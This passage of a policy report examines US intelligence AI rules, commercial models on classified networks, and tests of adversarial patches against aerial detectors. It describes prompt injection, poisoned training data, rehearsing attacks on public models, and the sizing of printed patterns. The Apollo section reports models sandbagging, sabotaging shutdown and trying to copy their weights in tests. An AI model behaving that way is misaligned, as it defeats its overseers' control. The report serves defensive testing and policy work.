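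ODNI also exempts an agency's evaluation of a product it is considering buying, as long as the agency doesn't otherwise use the product in operations. This lets buyers try many products quickly, but the directive sets no requirements for these trials, even though a purchase may depend on them. Any attack testing has to come from the buyer's own plan or from the later approval for use.

The remaining exemption covers AI that a larger department provides to an agency within it, that the agency doesn't use for intelligence, and that runs outside IC networks. A department's travel-booking assistant might qualify, and an opponent would gain little from deceiving it.

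### Memorandum 11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, applies to agencies including the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Its four stated aims are adopting AI faster, adapting commercial and open-source products, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". An agency might meet that requirement by showing that a system was designed well, without measuring how it performs. However, a separate sentence requires testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) to assure qualities including the integrity and availability of AI systems.

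The White House defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Robustness is more relevant to deception because opponents look for conditions that the designers didn't plan for. But the definition requires only a variety of circumstances, so a detector that works in snow, haze and dusk would meet it even if a single type of camouflage netting defeated it. The definition also doesn't specify what level of performance must be maintained.

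Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. The definition doesn't specify who does the shaping. A language model that readily follows instructions is easy for its owner to steer, but prompt injection exploits the same tendency. An agency needs a model that follows its staff's instructions and ignores instructions hidden in the documents it reads, so the agency has to test for both behaviors.

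Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An intelligence agency can monitor a model as it runs but may learn the outcome too late to correct anything, as happened with Iraq.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on. The reference to contracts suggests that the drafters were thinking mainly of suppliers. No agency could literally comply where adversaries are concerned, because an adversary can degrade a launcher detector's performance by hiding its launchers. A workable rule would specify how much degradation is acceptable and against what kind of opponent.

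Some of the practical measures are more promising. The White House ordered a plan for computing facilities that should include a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money. Testers could stage decoys and plant forged files there, which would give them the ground truth that real deception cases rarely supply. Government and company teams could also attack AI systems in joint exercises, although the memorandum lists these only as something that partnerships "may include".

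### The missing minimum

Memorandum 11 "rescinds and replaces" the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25 of October 2024 and "associated guidance". ODNI had based Directive 505 partly on Memorandum 25 and a companion framework on AI governance and risk management. The IC's own risk framework must incorporate at least the use restrictions and risk management practices in those two documents, and agencies must carry out impact assessments consistent with them.

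Directive 505 probably survives, because it rests on the National Security Act and other laws as well as on presidential policy. It is less clear whether its minimum practices survive. One could argue that ODNI adopted the Biden practices as its own policy in January 2025 and that they stay in force until ODNI amends the directive. One could also argue that a directive cannot keep practices in force after the President has withdrawn them. The second reading would also weaken the rule on waivers, since agencies would have no minimum practices to waive and therefore no waivers to report. The case for the practices' survival would be stronger if the IC's chief AI officer had written them into a separate IC framework before June 2026.

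The White House gave the budget director and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to produce the replacement, a policy on governing AI in national security systems. It is supposed to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for the government's other AI systems. For ordinary cybersecurity, however, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* sets requirements for national security systems that equal or exceed those for other federal systems. That would have been a better starting point for AI too, because foreign intelligence services have more reason to deceive an imagery detector than to deceive a benefits office's chatbot.

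Two other documents were due on 3 October. One is a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, with guidance that sets baseline security practices. The other is a set of standardized TEVV methods from the DNI and the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense), who is to work through the director of the National Security Agency. This set matters most for attack testing because it could supply the common tests that Directive 505 lacks.

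It is unclear whether officials met any of these deadlines. No public copy of the policy, the strategy or the methods is easy to find, but that is weak evidence that the deadlines were missed. The methods were due in October to White House officials, who review them before any publication, and parts may be classified. The memorandum also has a classified annex, due on the same day as the governance policy. The documents' titles may also be unfamiliar, because MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reports that Trump has directed the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official documents. In the same report, the acting federal chief information security officer describes a new working group on AI security governance, so some of the government's wider framework was still being developed in mid-October.

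For now, agencies work under the two statutes, the parts of Directive 505 that don't depend on Memorandum 25, and the general policy in Memorandum 11. Once the new governance policy is issued, agencies must update their own rules, and ODNI must revise any part of Directive 505 that conflicts with it. ODNI is free to fix the directive's reference to Memorandum 25 sooner.

### The dispute over speed

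In Memorandum 11, the White House blames previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and for making advanced technology hard for the armed forces to obtain. The memorandum gives no examples or figures, but the concern is serious because a tool that spends a year in review can't help during that time with imagery that would otherwise go unread, as the pictures of Pokhran did in 1998. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that the memorandum is also meant to harden AI systems against foreign theft and manipulation.

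The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, takes the opposite view. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights, civil liberties and privacy law. This complaint applies whether or not an opponent attacks these systems. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, praises parts of the memorandum, criticizes others and looks to Congress for next steps.

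Some evidence comes from the Defense Department, which includes several of the 18 intelligence organizations. The Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published for Congress on 14 October 2026, examined the department's program for responsible AI. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), auditors found that 29 of the program's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts as of February. A council meant to help the military services and defense agencies solve problems together did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four of these services and agencies said more collaboration could have eased difficulties they faced in that period.

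These figures don't show whether the earlier rules slowed adoption. According to GAO, the department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, but nobody can say how many there would have been under lighter rules. Given the staffing figures, it seems unlikely that the department suffered from too much oversight. An office with three people also can't run many of the attack tests in the new testing methods, however clear the instructions are. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. He is right about tools that read deceptive material, because a detector that an opponent can fool is both ineffective and irresponsible to buy.

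The two administrations are also closer on speed than the dispute suggests. Congress wrote section 3334m "to accelerate and increase the adoption" of AI, and ODNI under Biden stated nearly the same aim in Directive 505. Neither administration published a minimum score that a model must reach when attacked. Trump's memorandum orders standardized test methods, which Directive 505 did not. The new rules will be stronger against deception than the ones they replaced if those methods specify what the opponent knows and how often a model may fail, but weaker if they measure only average accuracy.

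### Duties and thresholds

Most of the numbers in these rules are deadlines for reports and notices. In the table, "measurable threshold" means a stated level of performance, not a deadline.

| Duty | Source | Legal force | Measurable threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines for evaluating models, with attack testing as one example of their content | U.S. Code, section 3334m | Statute, binding on the DNI | No |
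| Track and evaluate the performance of AI | U.S. Congress, section 6602 | Statute, binding on the head of each agency | No |
| Test for unexpected performance shifts | ODNI, Directive 505 | IC policy, binding on each agency | No. The agency chooses the interval. |
| Obtain approval before using malicious techniques on the agency's AI | ODNI, Directive 505 | IC policy | No |
| Audit AI, register models and track their provenance | ODNI, Directive 505 | IC policy | No |
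| Keep inputs and outputs traceable | ODNI, Directive 505 | IC policy, as far as practicable | No |
| Tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced data | ODNI, Directive 505 | IC policy, with exceptions for security and operations | No |
| Report waivers of minimum practices | ODNI, Directive 505 | IC policy | No. The deadline is three days. |
| Follow the minimum practices taken from Memorandum 25 | ODNI, Directive 505 | Uncertain since the President rescinded Memorandum 25 | Uncertain until a replacement is public |
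| Ensure that AI is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable | White House, Memorandum 11 | Presidential direction, which outsiders cannot enforce in court | No |
| Submit standardized TEVV methods | White House, Memorandum 11 | Presidential direction, due 3 October 2026 | None in the memorandum. The methods could contain one. |

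## Commercial models on classified networks

US intelligence agencies now run some of the same language models that the public uses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that his company, which makes the Claude models, was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. He lists intelligence analysis among their uses. US rules set no minimum score for a model under attack, so each agency has to decide how much resistance to deception is enough. With a commercial model, it has to decide this about a product it didn't build and can only partly inspect.

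### From the vendor's release to the analyst

Agency staff can read a commercial model's documentation and try its public version, but they normally can't see the training data or the full results of the company's own tests. They therefore depend on the vendor to protect against poisoned data and tampering during development. The *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024), archived by ETO AGORA, says agencies should review the training data before acquiring a foundation model, but only "to the extent reasonable and practicable". Agencies probably can't review much of the data for a model trained on a large part of the public web.

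Opponents can also rehearse an attack on the public version of a commercial model. They can buy an account and rewrite a planted document until the model summarizes it the way they want, whereas to fool a custom-built classified detector they have to train a substitute and hope that the attack also works on the real one. The rehearsal won't be exact, because the agency adds its own instructions and filters, but testers should assume that opponents have had as many tries as they wanted.

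The next step is moving the model to a classified network, which usually has no internet connection. ClearanceJobs' *What AI Looks Like Inside the CIA* (2026) describes a panel where two CIA officials told vendors to ask first whether their product will run on a classified network, since success on unclassified systems doesn't guarantee it. How much the agency can inspect after the move depends on whether it has access to the model's weights. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) gives the example of Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama that Scale AI trained further on military doctrine, international humanitarian law and IC guides. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so an agency's testers can use them to calculate the inputs most likely to cause an error. With a closed model, the agency may see only prompts and outputs, even if the servers are in its own building.

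A reseller or cloud provider may also have changed how the model behaves. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* describes a White House budget office memo under which such a vendor may have to disclose the "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters" it has added. The memo is meant to promote political neutrality, but the disclosures would also help testers. If a filter silently removes violent passages, a summary of a militia's messages could omit the threats. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, though it encourages agencies to follow it there, so an intelligence agency should ask for the same list in its contract.

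The agency then connects the model to its own material. From this point it can inspect most of what matters, because it controls the documents and the access rules. But the connection may give the tool access to sources that its user is not allowed to read, and the tool can reveal them in a summary, according to an article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. The agency has to test for this itself, since the vendor has never seen the documents.

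When a model's answer draws on a retrieved report, analysts can open the report and judge its source. They can't do this when the answer comes from what the model learned in training, and the original source could be a web page that an opponent wrote. An agency can reduce this risk by having the tool mark any statement that no retrieved document supports.

An update replaces the model's weights, so the earlier test results apply to a model that the analysts no longer use. A new version can have a better average score and still make errors that the old one did not. Suppose the old version correctly translated a militia's slang for ammunition, and the new one translates it as "supplies". Every summary that depends on the word will change, and the average score may not show it. The agency also has to repeat any fine-tuning, because it was done on the old weights, and check that its filters still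 work.

On a network with no outside connection, the vendor can't change the model unannounced. The agency can choose the date of an update, run both versions on the same material and compare where their outputs differ. But a flaw that the vendor has fixed in the public version stays in the classified one until somebody transfers the new version, and opponents may learn from the public fix what to try.

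### New models within ten days

Israel Soong, deputy director of the CIA's Office of AI, said at a Federal News Network webinar in February 2026 that the agency can in some cases make new models available to users seven to ten days after their release. According to the original report of his remarks, MeriTalk's *CIA Enters Scale Phase of AI Adoption*, he also said that the agency had partnered with four major cloud providers and built a repository of models, which presumably makes this speed possible. The figure covers the faster cases and measures when models become available, not when testing is complete.

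In June 2026, Ratcliffe argued for faster technology acquisition in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026). He said that before he became CIA director, acquiring a new technology for the whole agency took as long as 24 months on average, and the security assessment took at least nine more. The whole process often took three years or longer, by which time the technology was out of date. He aims to complete most acquisitions within six months, and he reported nearly 400 acquisitions in half a year. CIA (2026) had announced the changes to acquisition in February, including centralized vetting of vendors and faster authorization of IT systems. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reports that ODNI is working on standards to speed up AI adoption across the intelligence community.

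Ratcliffe argued that no approach to new technology is risk-free, so the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He is right that waiting is also risky, since an opponent can hide things in an unread archive without any deception.

An agency can correct course only if it discovers its mistakes. Users complain the same day when a chatbot crashes or a search tool returns nonsense, but they have no reason to complain about a clear, faithful summary of a report they don't know is fabricated. The CIA took more than four years to recall Curveball's fabricated reporting. Ratcliffe's approach suits tools whose mistakes show up quickly, but he didn't distinguish them from tools whose mistakes can go unnoticed.

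The Cipher Brief's article makes the opposing argument that an organization should prove it can govern and test AI before it expands the use of AI in missions. The article calls for five things:

- an inventory of AI uses, including unofficial ones
- records of where data came from and how it changed along the way
- tests on the agency's own kind of work, with poisoned documents, prompt injection and invented citations among them
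- monitoring after deployment, with clear thresholds for pausing or removing a tool
- human reviewers who know exactly what they must verify.

The article also rejects "slow-rolling" AI "into irrelevance", and Soong told the January panel about plans for an AI governance board and a risk roadmap. Both sides therefore want speed and safeguards. They disagree about how much evidence an agency needs before analysts start using a tool, and that amount should depend on what the tool is used for.

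Ten days is enough time to gather some kinds of evidence about a new model. An agency that already has a set of 2,000 test documents, some with planted falsehoods, can run the model on them overnight. But ten days is too short to build such a set, or for a skilled team to spend a month attacking the model. A reasonable compromise would be to release the new model for searching and writing code once it passes the stored tests, and keep the old one for summarizing intelligence reports until the attack team has finished. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, called speed without proper testing "a catastrophe waiting to happen" in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026).

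Directive 505's 30-day notice rule for changes that affect other agencies may also delay model updates. To replace the model behind a shared service ten days after the vendor's release, the CIA would have to give notice before the release. It could avoid this by offering the new model alongside the old one.

### The interim guidance and section 6603

The interim guidance is mainly about Americans' privacy. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence activities, allows agencies to collect, keep and share information about Americans only under guidelines the Attorney General has approved. Those guidelines were written for databases of separate records. In late 2024, government lawyers explained how to apply them to foundation models, and ODNI published their explanation.

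Under the guidance, an agency has "acquired" a model when it hosts or accesses the model on different terms from the public. Acquiring a model doesn't generally count as collecting its training data, but it may if the agency has the ability, authority and intention to retrieve that data in its original form. A prompt can count as collection if it returns information the agency doesn't already hold and somebody then saves or uses that information.

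An agency that adapts a model with information covered by its guidelines must follow the guidelines' rules on use, querying, retention and sharing. Feldman argues that these rules make no sense for a model that has been trained on the information. Training slightly changes a very large set of weights and leaves no record in the model that the agency could delete, as it could from a database. He expects cautious agencies to conclude that they can't develop their own models and to rely on commercial ones that are harder to inspect and secure.

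This would be a loss, because an agency's files on past fabricators and decoys are the best available material for teaching a model to notice deception. But Feldman is predicting how lawyers will read the rule, and the guidance does permit fine-tuning. The problem is probably smaller for imagery than for intercepted messages, because photographs of foreign missile sites rarely concern Americans. An agency can also leave the model's weights unchanged and let it search a separate document store, from which records can still be deleted. Feldman would amend the guidelines and give agencies a safe harbor for models with verifiable privacy protections. He acknowledges that models sometimes memorize passages from their training data.

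Whether the interim guidance is still in force is publicly unsettled, because Memorandum 11 rescinded the guidance "associated" with Memorandum 25 without listing which documents that covered. The interim guidance looks associated, since it relies throughout on the AI framework that accompanied Memorandum 25 and ties its six-monthly reviews to that memorandum. Feldman, writing in July 2026, found no public revision from any of those reviews. But the guidance also interprets an executive order and guidelines that Memorandum 11 left unchanged, which suggests it may still be in force. In late November 2026 the IC's website still listed it on a page headed *SI Ethics*, with "AI" changed to "SI" for "super intelligence". The listing is weak evidence, because the page also includes the Memorandum 25 framework, which the White House almost certainly meant to rescind.

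The privacy rules bind agencies either way because they come from the executive order. The parts that the guidance added, which are the most useful against a bad supplier, are in doubt. They include the review of training data and the instruction not to acquire a model unless its value outweighs the risks that the agency can't mitigate.

Section 6603 of the fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply the intelligence community's AI policies "to the greatest extent possible" to publicly available models hosted in classified environments (ETO AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*). This makes it hard for a vendor or agency to argue that a chatbot needs no testing because millions of people already use it. Public use is also little evidence of how a model handles forged intelligence reports.

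Congress also requires the IC's chief AI officer, or another officer whom the DNI chooses, to set testing standards in proportion to risk. These must include benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and object detection. A second set of standards must describe secure computing environments where agencies can test a model before they buy it. This requirement is stricter than the older statute's optional guidelines. In such an environment, an agency could try a model on classified examples of deception, which it could never send to a vendor's public service. The standards must cover qualities such as safety and trustworthiness, but Congress again left out resistance to attack. It also set no deadline.

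### Control after delivery

Memorandum 11 rules out the power to disable or degrade a system. It also requires that no company or adversary can prevent the system's use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House threatened to end the contracts of companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year, and must report each one to the President's science and national security advisers within 30 days.

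The demand followed a dispute with Anthropic. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes for CFR that the company refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on use for "all lawful purposes" and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. One question in the resulting lawsuits is whether the company could interfere with a model already in use. Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it can't see its models after deployment and has no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic*, 2026). It also says it no longer has any access to them (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026). Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a model on a network that the company can't reach.

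If the claim is correct, an isolated network already meets much of the White House's demand, but it also prevents the vendor from watching for new attacks and blocking them, as it can on its public service. The agency has to do this work itself and can't easily ask for help, because the attack may be classified. The vendor can still decline to supply the next version, and isolation does not remove a hidden trigger that was already in the weights at delivery.

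Much depends on contracts that outsiders haven't seen. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that she was waiting to see what the policy "looks like in a clause". The most useful clauses for dealing with deceptive inputs would require the vendor to report known weaknesses, give notice of changes, and let the agency keep running an old version while it tests a new one. A clause against kill switches would not protect against deceptive inputs such as planted documents.

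The White House also wants agencies to use several vendors, so that no single vendor has too much leverage over the government. This also gives some protection against deception, because differences between two models' outputs can show a human reader which documents to check. But attacks that work on one model often work on others, and if two models read the same forgery, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

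### What to ask of the supplier and the model

Britain has a more developed proposal for dealing with suppliers. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, propose that suppliers complete a "system card" with evidence on legal, supply chain, performance, security and ethical questions. Agency staff would review the card against the intended use, and contracts would require the supplier to provide what the reviewers need.

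The card is better than a general promise because the agency can see from its blank spaces what the supplier doesn't know or won't say. But suppliers can report only on tests they can run. A company that has never seen a real case of foreign deception can't say how its model would handle one, so the agency has to add those results itself.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, is concerned with danger from the model itself. A misaligned model pursues goals that its developers and users didn't intend, and Apollo calls this "scheming" when the model also hides its goals or abilities. Apollo's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends that defense and intelligence agencies test for eight such behaviors, including lying, deliberately answering questions wrongly, sabotaging a task, and secretly using a restricted tool. Such a model could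 give an analyst a false summary even if every document was genuine.

Apollo wants agencies to start in controlled settings and move on to realistic ones, first with unclassified material and few permissions. Agencies would return a model to the earlier stage if it showed any worrying behavior. They would record the results they expect beforehand and compare them with what they find. Until new federal guidance takes effect, agencies could put acceptable failure rates into prototype agreements. Apollo leaves the agencies to set those rates.

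The evidence for scheming comes from test environments, where Apollo says researchers have seen models underperform on purpose, sabotage their own shutdown and try to copy what they believed to be their weights. This evidence doesn't establish how often models do so in ordinary use. Apollo concedes that finding no scheming doesn't prove there is none, so it recommends separate "control" tests of whether the agency's safeguards would contain a model that was scheming undetected. Control tests are worth running even for readers who doubt the tests for scheming, because the same limits on tools and access also contain a model hijacked by a planted instruction.

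### How commercial practice compares

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act will require developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used for credit scoring, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Where appropriate, they will also need measures against poisoned data, tampered components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The US statutes on intelligence AI impose no such duty, and neither they nor the EU Act set a minimum score.

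Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because national security is the responsibility of the member states, which can set their own rules. The Act's requirement to resist data poisoning will therefore apply to a European bank's credit scorer but not to a European spy service's launcher detector. The exclusion depends on how a system is used, so a company that sells the same model to both customers must still meet the Act's requirements for the bank. The spy service may benefit from that work, but it can't assume that its opponents resemble the bank's.

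The Act also excludes fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit, though few commercial systems face more determined opponents. Companies that use fraud detection defend themselves because they lose money when they don't. Their systems are a fairer comparison for intelligence than ordinary business software.

| | Ordinary business use | Fraud, spam and malware detection | Intelligence analysis |
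|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Mostly accidents and unusual inputs | Criminals who probe the system daily, and some states | States and individuals who want to cause a false judgment |
| Ground truth | Labeled samples and complaints | Disputed charges, user reports and captured files | Often years late, sometimes never |
| Cost of error | Refunds, lost sales and legal claims | Many small losses, with occasional large ones | Can fall on a single decision, such as going to war |
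| Access to model internals | Little, for a bought model | Full, for a detector built in-house | Full for open weights, often little for closed models |
| Update speed | Often whenever the vendor chooses | Daily or faster | When the agency brings a new version across |
| Incident disclosure | Contracts, regulators and the press | Companies also share attack samples | Mostly secret |
| Outside review | Customers, researchers and regulators | Independent laboratories as well | Inspectors general, auditors and congressional committees |

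Secrecy makes the last two rows hard to change. When hackers broke into an unclassified CIA and ODNI system in November 2026, the public learned of it from people who spoke to a reporter (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*). Agencies have good reasons not to announce such breaches, since opponents would like to know which attacks worked. But agencies could share incidents with each other through a classified channel, much as antivirus companies exchange samples of malicious files.

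Banks and email providers get labeled examples of fraud and spam from their customers. A cardholder who disputes a strange charge gives the bank one within weeks, and an email user gives one by pressing the "report" button. These labels are imperfect but plentiful, and the companies can retrain their models before a new trick does too much damage. An intelligence agency can also retrain quickly, but it can't get labels in such numbers.

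Malware detection resembles intelligence more closely when the attacker is a state. In 2012 researchers found Flame, a sophisticated spying program that had infected computers in the Middle East. Mikko Hypponen, of the Finnish antivirus company F-Secure, wrote in Wired that his company then searched its archive and found samples it had held since 2010. Its automated systems had received the files, but nobody had marked them for a closer look. Despite a strong commercial motive and long experience with hostile software, F-Secure missed Flame for two years because it had no feedback showing its mistake.

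A bank that blocks every suspicious payment never finds out which ones were honest, so it can let a small random sample through and see what happens. Analysts could similarly check a random sample of the images that a launcher detector rejected. Suppose it rejects 100,000 images a month, and 50 of them contain launchers. Analysts who check 1,000 at random have only about a 39 percent chance of seeing at least one. They can improve the odds by sampling more heavily around bases where they expect launchers, though an opponent may know which bases those are. The check works only for launchers that a person can recognize in the image, so it will miss those hidden under good netting.

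## Satellite imagery with camouflage, decoys and forgeries

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) analyzes satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, and software usually processes an image before an analyst there looks at it. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, NGA's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that computer vision helps analysts know "which images to look at", according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. The limited public evidence on how hard it is to fool that software comes from a few field experiments, the war in Ukraine and research on forged images.

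### From pixels to boxes and scores

A satellite image is too large for a detector to process at once, so software first cuts it into tiles. For each tile, a neural network computes features such as edges and textures at several scales and proposes boxes that might contain an object. YOLOv3, a detector that researchers often attack, lays three grids over the tile and proposes three boxes for every grid cell, or about 4,000 boxes for a tile 256 pixels square. Each box has an "objectness" score between 0 and 1, which estimates whether it contains any object, and separate scores for classes such as car or ship. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.5. Where several boxes cover the same object, it keeps the one with the highest score.

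Testers grade a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes that people drew. They divide the area two boxes share by the total area they cover, and count a match if the result exceeds a cutoff such as 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that it found. If a test set has 40 launchers, and the detector draws 50 boxes of which 30 are right, its precision is 60 percent and its recall is 75 percent. With a lower confidence threshold, the detector finds more launchers but also draws more false boxes. Average precision combines precision and recall across all thresholds into one number between 0 and 1, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that number over the classes.

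Concealment lowers a detector's recall, and decoys lower its precision. But the measured precision falls only if the testers know which objects are decoys. If a labeler marks a good decoy as a launcher, a detector that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. The problem could be large, because NGA relies on enormous numbers of labeled images. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* includes a news report of plans to spend more than $700 million on labeling, probably over several years. It also credits Maven, the military's main computer vision program, with improving models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That would be an achievement, but a decoy that fools human image analysts will fool the labelers and the people in the comparison, and probably the model too.

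### What AGAIM evaluates

In September 2024 NGA launched a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, which comes from imagery and maps. NGA said that accreditation "evaluates the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures" (NGA, 2024). Here "robustness" describes the procedures, so a program with careful records and repeatable tests might earn accreditation for a detector that nobody had tested against camouflage, unless the reviewers asked about it.

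There is a good argument for accrediting procedures, because a sound process can produce fresh evidence each time a model is updated. But the process has to include the right tests. NGA says AGAIM aims to ensure that models are reliable, safe and trustworthy through a standardized framework, but the agency does not appear to have published the criteria, the number of models assessed or whether AGAIM tests for deception.

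Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director when the pilot launched, wanted it to lead to common standards across the Defense Department. In DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation*, he stressed positive identification, because a mistake could mean "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". He was thinking of false detections that lead to a wrong target. An opponent who hides launchers causes missed detections, which accreditation tests designed mainly to catch false identifications could overlook.

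NGA has since opened a form of accreditation to companies. In May 2026 it invited them to submit computer vision models to a 90-day validation process, according to ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence* (2026). Accredited models could have an advantage in contract competitions because they count as vetted for operational use. The article doesn't name AGAIM, but the process is presumably AGAIM or something that grew out of it.

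An outside check matters more as NGA buys detections as a service. *AI-powered object detection technology to be provided to NGA by Maxar* (Taylor, 2025) describes a contract under which Maxar, a satellite company, supplies machine detections of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars within hours of taking the images. Maxar validates its models with another company, Enabled Intelligence. As the seller, Maxar has an interest in a favorable validation result, and neither company necessarily knows which decoys NGA's opponents are using.

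### Printed patterns seen from above

Researchers have repeatedly fooled aerial detectors by editing images. Far fewer experiments have tested printed patterns photographed outdoors from above, and the two best known are several years old and have conflicting results.

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patterns on or around three cars. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of the detector, a version of YOLOv3, and with photographs of the same street and car park they would use for the test. One design was a sheet on the car's roof, 1.19 by 0.84 meters. The other was three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 meters long. They filmed the street from a building at a height of 40 meters and the car park from a drone at 60 meters.

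They then divided each car's average objectness score with the pattern by its average score without the pattern. In the street, the ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34 for the roof sheets, and 0.43 or 0.75 for the strips. In the car park, the roof sheets gave ratios of 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 on three different cars. At a ratio of 0.34, a car that normally scores 0.9 would score about 0.3, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it. At a ratio of 0.75, the car would score almost 0.7, and the detector would still find it.

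Du and colleagues did not print a random pattern for comparison. In their edited pictures, a random roof pattern reduced the score by 29 percent in the street and 51 percent in the car park. Some of the outdoor effect therefore probably came from covering the roof, whatever the pattern.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that patterns designed to fool object detectors worked well when added to images digitally. On one set of aerial pictures, the larger pattern cut a detector's mean average precision from 0.45 to zero, while a random pattern of the same size cut it to 0.27. The team also tested printed patterns in the California desert, attaching some to a Jeep, laying others on the ground along its route, and filming it with a drone, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 meters).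 They found no frame in which a printed pattern worked as intended.

They attribute the result to scale. They had designed one pattern as a square 160 pixels wide in satellite images where each pixel covers 30 centimeters, so it represented a square 48 meters wide, but they printed it 1.2 meters wide. In one example, shrinking a digital pattern to 89.5 percent of its original size was enough to stop the attack from working. Du's team had matched the size of the digital pattern to that of the printed one, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

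Hartnett and colleagues concluded that such attacks do not pose a serious threat to overhead detectors with current methods, and suspected that a much larger budget would not change this. Their desert test supports only the narrower claim that patterns fail when the attacker gets the scale wrong. Their detectors were also weak. The one they trained on satellite images scored 0.05 on its own test set, compared with 0.28 for the winner of a public contest on the same data. They acknowledged that they explored only a small part of the possible conditions.

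An attacker should find it easier to plan for scale against a satellite than against a drone, because a satellite stays at a fairly steady height and its resolution can often be estimated. But a satellite image gives the attacker fewer pixels to work with. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) considers a decal 2 meters wide, which covers about 36 pixels from side to side at 5.6 centimeters per pixel. At 30 centimeters per pixel it would cover fewer than seven, and the sensor would average away any detail smaller than a pixel. Printed patterns on cars are therefore probably more of a problem for drone video than for satellite images. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) presents patches meant to hide aircraft, which have more room for a pattern than cars do.

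Shrestha and colleagues also ran the most carefully controlled recent test. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colors to measure which colors their printer could reproduce, and limited the attack to those. They compared every result with a control pattern of the same size. In simulated drone images, the decals added no more than 2.6 percentage points to the attack success rate on any of the four object detectors tested, although they did better against some models that label every pixel. Outdoors, printed decals had no detectable effect. However, the outdoor test was too small to confirm or refute the simulation's prediction of a 12.1 percent success rate, because its results were compatible with a true rate of up to 13.3 percent.

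Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, reuse the outdoor scores that Du's team published in 2021. The citation above the table indicates this, and the number of video frames is the same. The two papers therefore count as one outdoor experiment, and the later paper does not independently confirm that printed patterns work.

In Woo and Lee's digital tests, a roof pattern designed to fool the detector reduced its mAP from 56 percent to 6 percent, while a random pattern reduced it to 20 percent. Covering part of the car, even with a random pattern, therefore accounts for about 36 of the 50 points lost. Simulated weather with no pattern reduced mAP from 56 to 34 percent. An opponent who covers vehicles with tarpaulins and waits for fog may not need an optimized pattern.

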